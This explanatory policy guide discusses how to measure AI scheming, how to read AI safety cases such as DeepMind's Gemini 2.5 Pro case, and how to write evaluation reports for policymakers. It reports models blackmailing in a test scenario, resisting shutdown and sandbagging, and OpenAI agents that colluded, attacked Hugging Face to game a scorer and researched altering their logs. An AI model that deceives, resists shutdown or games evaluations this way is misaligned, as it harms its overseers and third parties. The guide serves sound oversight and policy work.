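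The bill defines this as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators". It gives two examples, "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" and "attempting to subvert oversight mechanisms or shutdown mechanisms". Unlike the research definition, the bill's doesn't require strategy or a misaligned goal.

The department would have to measure each part differently. For hidden capabilities, it could compare a model's scores with and without a reason to do badly. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model that developers wouldn't deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly, and its score fell. But the department would need to rule out that the model was just following instructions, as one did in another study when researchers told it to give wrong answers to dangerous questions.

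Attempts to subvert oversight are easier to count, provided the department decides how to treat contradictory instructions. For example, a model that ignores a shutdown command after being told to finish its task "at all costs" is still following an instruction.

Hidden objectives are the hardest to measure, because nobody has an independent record of a model's "true" objective to compare with what the model writes. The department would also need to know how often risky situations arise in use (s in the formula above). The bill lets the department request any information necessary for the programme, but does not list usage records among its examples.

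The bill also doesn't exclude behaviour that testers provoke. By contrast, *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, counts a model's deceptive techniques as an incident only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Without that condition, a department that reran Anthropic's scenario 100 times could record 96 adverse incidents. It might also record none, because a model that states its blackmail demand openly isn't obviously deceiving anyone.

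### Does it matter why a model misbehaves?

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many scientists took this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

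They see similar mistakes in the scheming literature, which they say relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and uses words like "pretending" too freely. One famous anecdote claims that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by saying it was blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

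This criticism applies only partly to the blackmail experiment, which had control conditions and 100 runs per model. Summerfield and colleagues mainly object that its story is too contrived to reveal much about what models would do elsewhere. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. If a model told to recommend one dessert wavers after reading that another is better, its wavering over a shutdown order may be no more a sign of bad intent.

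Behaviour can do harm whatever its inner cause. If an AI agent leaks a company's blueprints, the company is harmed whether the agent was pursuing a goal or imitating fiction. Summerfield and colleagues accept that capability alone creates some risk, but they consider it a different order of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The 37% result shows that the models in Anthropic's test were not fully compliant.

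A regulator can decide whether an agent may send emails unsupervised from its behaviour alone, but predicting what it will do in new situations requires some idea of the cause. If a model is responding to cues in a story, removing the cues may solve the problem, whereas a model that pursues a goal could try another way to reach it. Developers can partly avoid the question of cause by arguing in a safety case that a model isn't able to scheme successfully.

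### The Hugging Face attack and the word "rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack began during a cyber evaluation, and nobody had written a scenario to tempt the agents into it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

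METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. They also researched ways to alter the records of their actions.

METR also uses mental language, but its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to support it, not just an anecdote. "Seemed" is still an important qualification, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked data on a small part of the relevant activity, and relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* kept the "seemed" when it quoted the finding.

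Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI in September. His office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* refers repeatedly to agents "going rogue" and to a "rogue operation". Journalists also used the word, including Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

METR's findings support calling the agents "rogue" in the sense of acting without authorisation and outside the developer's control, but not in the sense of turning against people to pursue an independent agenda, because the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Blumenthal mentioned cheating, but he listed it alongside the search for weaknesses in other companies' systems, as if the agents had two separate aims. In METR's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to cheat.

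The difference affects what a legislator would ask OpenAI to fix. Test-gaming calls for solvable tasks, better isolation and closer monitoring, while a hidden agenda would also require finding out where it came from. METR's explanation isn't especially reassuring, though, because agents that attack a company to improve a test score could do similar damage to meet a sales target.

Other officials have described the danger without implying a motive. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. This wording would cover the July attack whatever its cause.

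The incident weakened Sacks's argument that such behaviour doesn't occur outside contrived scenarios. The agents didn't blackmail anyone and were still in an evaluation, but they attacked a real company. The incident doesn't confirm Anthropic's 96% figure or provide a rate to replace it. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. If there were 30,000, only about 2% took part. The attackers also recruited and directed one another, so METR's 700 attackers are not independent observations of how a model behaves.

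OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, the company reported that these safeguards reduce the propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would turn a rate of 50% into one in 200, and 1% into one in 10,000, so Hawley's investigators would need the starting rate to judge how much protection the safeguards provide.

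## Reading a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer that can't measure how often its model would scheme may still be able to argue that the model lacks the skill to do serious damage by scheming. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise housing have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks.

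### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The top claim is the one a decision depends on, and sub-claims support it. A defeater is a reason why some part of the argument might fail.

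The example in this table comes from a template for arguing that a model won't cause serious harm through cyber attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies one branch of that template.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. |
| Sub-claim | The system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack. |
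| Claim below that | The developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. |
| Claims at the bottom | Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the system goes offline within one more. |
| Evidence | The emergency shutdown procedure worked in a test. |
| Defeaters | New kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks. Managers may ignore the procedure because they want to keep the system online. |

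The argument at the bottom is simple addition: one, five and one make seven. The step above it is harder to accept because an attacker could do a lot of damage in a week. A seven-day limit therefore doesn't establish "no risk" unless another part of the case deals with that week. A reader can notice this without knowing anything about cyber attacks.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Under its rules, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one. The developer can answer the defeater, change the system, or assess the remaining risk and openly accept it.

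### Safe for what, where and until when

A system can be "safe" in a safety case and still carry some risk. Feakins and colleagues use the definition "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A nuclear plant, for example, always has some risk of a radioactive spill, and someone has to decide how much of it to accept. Under British regulation, risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

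A conclusion about one use may therefore be useless for another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to write software with a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, and hopes to reuse DeepMind's safety case. But that case covers only use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and only "severe" harm, which outside reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit is $10 million. A failure that cost $500 million would be fifty times RobotCorp's limit but would not contradict DeepMind's claim.

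Safety cases also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on models that another company maintains and can update outside their control. A ministry may then be using a different version from the one the safety case covers.

### Why confidence shrinks along a chain

If a top claim depends on several independent claims that must all be true, its probability is the product of theirs. With five claims held at 95% each, that gives:

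0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If the conclusion of a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. An American intelligence analyst could call each claim "very likely" and the conclusion only "likely". An official who checks the claims one at a time and finds each convincing can easily miss that the conclusion is much less certain.

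Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. They considered that extremely hard to achieve for any of them. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, confidence in the claim was about 17%. The branch was only a small part of a full safety case.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the claims are independent. In the seven-day example, the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so one budget cut could weaken all three. The decision to shut down also depends on what the monitoring finds. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if they all fail in the same circumstances, and 50% if no two ever fail together, because the ten 5% chances of failure then add up.

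When a developer offers two arguments and needs only one to succeed, shared causes of failure make it more likely that both fail. If each argument has a 90% chance of succeeding and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If anything that makes one fail also makes the other fail, that chance is 10%, and the second argument adds nothing.

Multiplying the confidence in each claim also penalises thoroughness, because a developer that replaces one vague claim with five precise ones will usually get a lower overall figure, even though readers can check the precise claims more easily. An exact confidence figure for a whole safety case therefore deserves suspicion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found such figures hard to produce credibly, but thought that trying to produce them improved the argument.

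Confidence of 60% in a safety case means there is a 40% chance that at least one necessary claim is false. This is not the same as a 40% chance of disaster, because the harm might never happen even if a claim is false.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team under Stephen Barrett of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, summarises the argument and examines it step by step.

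DeepMind began by claiming that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its surroundings) and stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing). The stealth would have to match that of the most skilled people. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

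DeepMind then gave the model tasks meant to stand in for these abilities, and concluded from its poor results that these abilities were insufficient. The model would need both, so lacking either would be enough to support the top claim. The argument also didn't require DeepMind to establish what the model's goals were, which is a much harder problem.

This gives DeepMind two chances to be right, but they aren't independent, because both rely on how the model behaved in tests. If the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, the stealth and awareness results could both be wrong.

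### What the outside reviewers found

Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the review, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind explained its top claim to them beforehand and could comment on a draft, but contact was otherwise limited. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirmation that it was safe.

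The reviewers could not find a definition of "severe harm" in DeepMind's safety case. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that DeepMind still had to state which harms its case covered. They used their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

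"Internal deployment" was unclear too, because it could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run Search, Android and Google's cloud services. A model that helps a few researchers write code has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change software on billions of phones. The safety case also didn't describe who would oversee the model or how they would intervene, although the comparison with employees depends on that oversight.

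The evidence for the main premises was thin. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. For the claim that a model needs situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus, but the reviewers thought its sources supported at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

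They offered two counterexamples to the premise about oversight, both cases in which faulty software caused large losses without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market and cost the firm more than $460 million.

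The CrowdStrike example is good, even though the incident was an accident. If ordinary checks can miss one disastrous mistake, they might also miss a deliberate change that looks like a mistake. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the company's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had mainly tested the model alone, whereas employees might use it with memory, tools and access to internal documents. A model set up this way may not need to work out where it is, because someone has already given it that information.

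The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the safety case had contributed to the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework called its approach to misalignment exploratory.

This uncertainty also affects how much weight the review deserves. The reviewers applied the standards of a deployment decision, which would be too strict for a research paper. They mentioned failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which they said no known method can establish through testing alone, even for conventional systems. They also marked DeepMind down for breaking the conventions of a particular notation. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed Assurance 2.0, which makes those complaints less interesting than the missing definitions.

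DeepMind itself had acknowledged that AI agents may act faster than people and have more opportunities to cause harm, that companies might oversee them less strictly than employees, and that its comparisons with human performance were few and noisy. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable, but they also called the case unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the whole field. Outsiders would have had little to criticise if DeepMind had published only its conclusion.

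### Questions that need no expertise

A legislative aide could have found several of these gaps by asking what the words meant.

| Question | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| How many deaths, or how much money, count as severe? | No figure |
| Who will use the model, and for what? | DeepMind or possibly all of Google, with no list of teams or tasks |
| Did you test the system that people will use? | Mainly the model alone |
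| Which decision depends on this case? | Unclear |
| When does the conclusion expire? | It covers immediate successors within four months, but lacks measurable criteria |
| Do the summary and the diagram make the same claim? | No. The summary has "almost certainly incapable" and the diagram "could not". |

Answering the last question takes only careful reading. The diagram's top claim uses "could not", which leaves no room for error, unlike "almost certainly incapable". It also covers severe harm of any kind, while most of the text concerns harm through scheming. An official who copied the claim into a briefing would therefore overstate both the certainty and the scope of the conclusion.

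The review gives some evidence that newcomers can find such gaps. Some members of the team had never worked on safety cases before, and the team spotted many of the problems on a first reading. But members with more experience of AI and safety work found more, and everyone had a scientific or technical background and had just studied the method. A legislator with no preparation would probably find fewer.

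Other gaps require specialists. An aide can ask whether poor results on a test task imply poor results in real use, or whether the model was sandbagging, but judging the answers takes knowledge of how models behave with different tools and prompts.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005 was supposed to find such dangers.

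In the Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated the loss of a Nimrod aircraft for the government, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

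BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. Anyone who asked how many hazards remained in those two categories would have learned that it was not. Haddon-Cave found that the technology company QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the work independently, had failed to do so properly.

The Nimrod case shows that having a safety case, or an outside reviewer, doesn't guarantee safety. But one disaster isn't enough to conclude that safety cases usually mislead people, because we can't tell from it how many other disasters they prevented. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases.

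### Do safety cases inform regulators or persuade them?

Lee and colleagues describe a safety case as a shared document that each group uses differently. Developers use it to show that they have tested for risks, regulators use it to check compliance before they approve a system, and auditors use it to hold the developer to account as the system changes. On this view, a safety case saves regulators from assembling an argument out of scattered test results.

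Critics worry that a developer will start from the conclusion it wants. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues, a group of AI researchers, objected that a developer could stop testing once it had a single compelling case.

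Feakins and colleagues relay both criticisms but think they apply to safety cases done badly. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made without scrutinizing it. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case done properly makes a developer gather evidence about risks throughout a system's life, which is roughly what Greenblatt wants. This is a fair description of good practice, but the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to follow it too.

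Barrett, Fox and colleagues accept that developers will argue for the conclusion they want. They compare a developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sided case does no harm in court because a prosecutor argues the other side. Safety cases would need opponents too, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm the system was safe.

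The comparison works only if the prosecutor is about as capable as the defence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that British regulators at a workshop complained of having too few technical experts, and that less than 1% of new American AI PhDs go into government. In the DeepMind review, one round of comments on one safety case took four person-months. At that rate, a regulator that received 20 cases a year would need about seven full-time reviewers to comment on each case once, and more to handle the developers' replies.

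The same safety case can therefore inform a well-staffed regulator and mainly persuade an understaffed one. The DeepMind reviewers guessed at the developer's reasons for publishing the case, which ranged from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. None of these reasons would change how much the missing definitions matter.

### Proposals for better arguments

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that existing AI safety cases start too late. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A developer that only tests a finished model can report that it found no problems, but not that it took care to prevent them.

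They propose that developers first identify hazards, then try to eliminate or reduce them, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon, this might mean removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, adding further safeguards, and monitoring its use after release. Their example safety case includes evidence for each stage. It is an illustration built on published research, so it doesn't establish that any existing model is safe.

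In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which would also move the safety argument earlier. One reason for this is that harm can happen before release, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. But before training there is no finished model to test, so a developer would have to rely on forecasts from earlier models and on measures such as isolation, monitoring and rules for stopping the run. A minister who hears that a training run "has a safety case" should expect a plan with conditions, and could reasonably ask which test result would make the developer stop and who has the authority to stop the run.

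Lee and colleagues want to make safety cases easier to build and compare. They propose standard templates, software that updates a case when new test results arrive, and a registry where government bodies can look up approved versions. A regulator could then see what had changed since the last version without rereading everything. But templates also make it easier to produce a document that only looks complete, which was part of the problem with the Nimrod safety case, and software that fills them in could make this worse.

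### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. They consider such a case "necessary but not sufficient" now that developers work under time pressure and AI can generate coherent documents.

They propose that the person who makes the decision also write a Personal Understanding Statement. Its top claim is that their understanding is sufficient for this decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they face this decision rather than another. For each of these, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities:

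| Ability | What a minister might have to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main conclusion follows from the evidence |
| Explain | Describe the argument in their own words |
| Predict | Work out what would change if one test turned out to be wrong |
| Challenge | Come up with a plausible reason why the argument might fail |
| Revise | Describe how the argument would have to change to support the decision |

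The five abilities come from the original source, but the examples are adapted for a minister. Prediction is probably the hardest to fake. Someone can memorise that a model "lacks stealth", but to predict what follows if the stealth tests were wrong, they have to know that DeepMind's argument would then depend entirely on situational awareness.

A minister can't understand every technical detail, so the proposal lets decision-makers rely on experts if they state why they trust those experts. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how a test works internally may be harmless if only its result matters, but decision-makers have reason to get help or wait if they don't understand an assumption that the whole decision depends on.

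The team tried its method for 12 weeks by playing roles at the fictional RobotCorp. They soon found problems with DeepMind's safety case that they couldn't fix from outside. They narrowed the plan from general use of Gemini to a coding agent for the product team, and eventually decided to invest in more safeguards and evidence instead of deploying it. Writing the statements also led team members to admit gaps in their understanding of an argument they had worked on themselves.

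These results are encouraging, but the people who designed the method also ran the trial and judged its success. They devised tests for the five abilities but did not take them, and nobody has tried the tests on real decision-makers, so we don't know whether a minister who passed would decide better than one who failed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also leave open what should happen when a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of these three judgements had an independent 90% chance of being sound, all three would be sound only about 73% of the time.

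## Writing an evaluation report that policymakers read correctly

Most officials who rely on a safety case or a system card will read only its summary. Wei (2025), a researcher at the think tank RAND, warned evaluators in his talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* that a policymaker might have one minute for a one-page briefing. The summary therefore has to be correct without the rest of the document.

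### The summary of the 1975 reactor safety study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend the law on liability for them. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. Their report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually known as WASH-1400. It was nearly a foot thick, with a main report of about 150 pages, eleven appendices and a short executive summary.

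No commercial reactor in the United States had melted down, so Rasmussen's team couldn't measure the risk by counting accidents. Instead, they estimated how often each part of a reactor would fail and worked out which combinations of failures would melt the core. As with the claims in a safety case, multiplying the probabilities of failure works only if the failures are independent. They often aren't independent in a fire, which can cause several failures at once.

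The executive summary compared the results with everyday dangers:

| Cause of death | Individual chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The nuclear figure covered only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explained this for two charts on an earlier page, but the table didn't repeat it. If an accident killed 10 people within weeks and another 1,000 through cancer over the following decades, the table would have included only the 10. The summary did mention cancers elsewhere, but described the increase as too small to detect easily.

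People who commented on the study often suggested that the charts say "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities". The study's staff never made the change.

The press release was even less careful, because it turned a comparison of disasters into a comparison of all fatal accidents. According to the summary, other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. According to the release, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) later quoted, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents".

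Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the subject, wrote to the commission with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In response, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that policymakers and the public read the summary far more than any other part, and that it described the study poorly. It understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the estimates. They wrote that an executive summary normally serves a decision-maker who is short of time, whereas this one addressed the public in a "generally soothing tone".

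The summary did give margins of error, in notes to its charts. According to these notes, the probability of a nuclear accident could be five times higher or lower than the estimate, so at worst nuclear disasters would be 2,000 times rarer than the others instead of 10,000 times. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the real margins were much wider, but they couldn't say how much wider, or even whether the estimates were too high or too low. Even if the estimates had been too low by a factor of 100, nuclear disasters would still have been 100 times rarer than the others, at least when counting only early deaths. The summary may have been right that the risk was comparatively small, but its readers had no good way to judge how far to trust it.

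The study's most dependable findings were about which kinds of accident contributed most to the risk. Small coolant leaks, sudden disturbances that require a shutdown, and human error were all important. Lewis and colleagues found that the commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this. These findings could help a regulator decide what to inspect far more than a comparison between reactors and lightning could.

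In January 1979, more than three years after publication, the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. It also stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable but kept using the method. From then on, staff had to include the Lewis report and the commission's statement when they sent out the study.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that people had misused the summary, but they didn't measure what policymakers concluded from it. The case is stronger evidence of how a summary can depart from its report than of how many readers the summary misled.

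### Caveats lost from the Iraq dossier

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers using information from the intelligence agencies. Tony Blair, the prime minister, said in the dossier that Iraq could deploy some weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes of an order. As the Acronym Institute explains in its summary of a later inquiry, the claim referred only to battlefield chemical and biological weapons, not to nuclear or longer-range weapons. Readers who pictured missiles aimed at distant cities could not tell from the claim that they had misunderstood it.

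Lord Butler's inquiry published its findings in the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). According to PBS (2004), it found that the dossier went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available" but not beyond them, and that the wording may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. The committee considered it a serious weakness that the dossier didn't make the JIC's warnings about the evidence clear enough. Publishing the dossier in the JIC's name made this worse, because readers gave the claims more weight than the intelligence supported.

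The UK Government's response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), promised to keep the government's case separate from the JIC's assessment in any future publication. JIC assessments also gained a box called "Assessment Base", describing how much intelligence supports the judgements. A witness told the Iraq Inquiry (*Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*) that the box is on the front page with the key judgements, so someone who reads only that page still sees the caveats.

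The later Iraq Inquiry agreed with Butler that it had been a mistake to combine an assessment with a case for action. The two need different language because an assessor chooses words that claim no more than the evidence supports, while a minister arranges the evidence to make an argument. AI developers face the same conflict in system cards, where they assess a model and also justify their decision to release it.

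Butler found that the Secret Intelligence Service had not checked its sources well enough, so even a carefully worded dossier would have contained unreliable reports. But its readers would have known how little evidence there was.

### What developers' reports leave out

Critics of AI developers also complain that the companies publish test results and a conclusion without showing how one leads to the other. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), in response to this problem, arguing that reports on chemical and biological tests often don't give outsiders enough information to judge the tests' quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade the result.

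In OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3, the model matched or beat human experts on most of the reported biology tests. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but concluded that o3 had not reached the High threshold. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have put the model over that threshold, so a legislator couldn't have predicted the verdict from the scores.

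Developers often have more information than they publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and notes that several developers already share many test details with outside bodies such as government AI institutes. They may have good reason to keep some of these details from the public, since a detailed description of a biological test could be dangerous, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts or the score that would have changed the verdict.

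By September 2026, OpenAI was explaining its reasoning more fully, at least for GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. It published enough about the threshold and the tests for readers to notice that the tests might not fully satisfy the threshold's wording. This is an improvement because it lets readers check the argument. Anthropic's risk rating of "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to check. Two examples can't show how common the problem still is, but they suggest that it varies a lot from one conclusion to another.

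### Start with the decision

A writer's first task is to name the decision that the report should inform. Wei advised evaluators to test capabilities that policymakers care about and can act on, and to connect the results with existing tools such as export controls. The same test of a model's hacking ability could serve a health minister deciding whether to warn hospitals and a trade minister deciding whether to restrict exports. The health minister needs to know how well the model performs against old, badly defended computers, while the trade minister needs to know whether foreign buyers could get an equally good model elsewhere.

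Part of this advice is risky. Wei said evaluators might choose capabilities that policymakers will respond to, even if these are not the most worrying in isolation. An official who sees only those results could misjudge where the danger lies. Wei also wanted reports to suggest what policymakers could do, which would again mix assessment with advocacy, as Butler criticised. A writer can avoid most of the problem by naming the decision in the summary and putting any recommendation in a separate part, attributed to whoever is making it.

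A report for several kinds of reader can offer different levels of detail. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, explains the law's general logic in its first part. The introduction to each later chapter gives the core of that chapter's argument, and only people who have to put the law into practice need the rest. This arrangement works if the report makes the same claims at every level of detail. In WASH-1400, the executive summary had a different purpose from the rest of the report.

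### State the claim, then what stands behind it

The report should then state its claim, which should be no broader than the test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. It separates qualities that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract ones such as intelligence. A model's correct sums are good evidence that people can use it as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

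The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Companies use high scores on it to claim that a model can reason, which is a much broader claim than that it picks the right answers. Even the narrower claim needs care. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

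Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest and least realistic test on what Wei called a ladder of evaluations. The higher rungs are open-ended questions, then long, multi-step tasks, and finally uplift studies with human participants. A summary should therefore name the kind of test in the same sentence as the score.

After the claim, the writer gives the comparison, the test conditions and the state of the safeguards. The conditions can change a result a lot. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for one of its models on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Either number would mislead a reader who didn't know how many attempts the score allowed.

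Comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. Wei warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. If five releases in a row each raise a score by 20%, the total rise is almost 150%, but a reader of any single report will see only the 20%. Evaluators can solve this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as a model from two years earlier or a person with a search engine.

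### Give the likelihood and what would change it

When writers express likelihood with a word such as "likely", they should put the numbers it stands for beside it in the sentence, because in experiments this helped readers far more than a separate key did. They should also state whether the numbers come from a test or from someone's opinion.

Sometimes there is too little evidence to estimate a risk as a single number. Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts in this position state the limits of their knowledge, and that nobody press them for anything more precise than bounds. For example, an AI developer could write that the chance of a certain harm is below 10% and that it has no basis for a closer estimate. This is less satisfying than "2%", but policymakers are much less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

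The writer then explains what would change the conclusion. For a reassuring finding, this could be a test result that would show the model is more dangerous than the developer believes, along with the date the developer expects that result. This lets officials tell a settled finding from a provisional one. It also makes the developer decide in advance what would count as bad news, which makes bad news harder to explain away later. Old versions of the report also need to carry any corrections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order to send out WASH-1400 only with its critique was a sensible solution for a printed report, but a developer can do better online by putting the correction at the top of the original.

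### Try the summary on outsiders

Writers who know what they meant by a sentence have trouble noticing what else it could mean. Before publication, they can give only the summary to people who resemble its readers, such as legislative aides who don't work on AI, and ask them to explain in their own words what the model did, whether its safeguards were on, how likely the harm is, and what nobody tested. The writers can then compare the answers with what they meant.

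This doesn't require many people. If 20% of readers would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 89%:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

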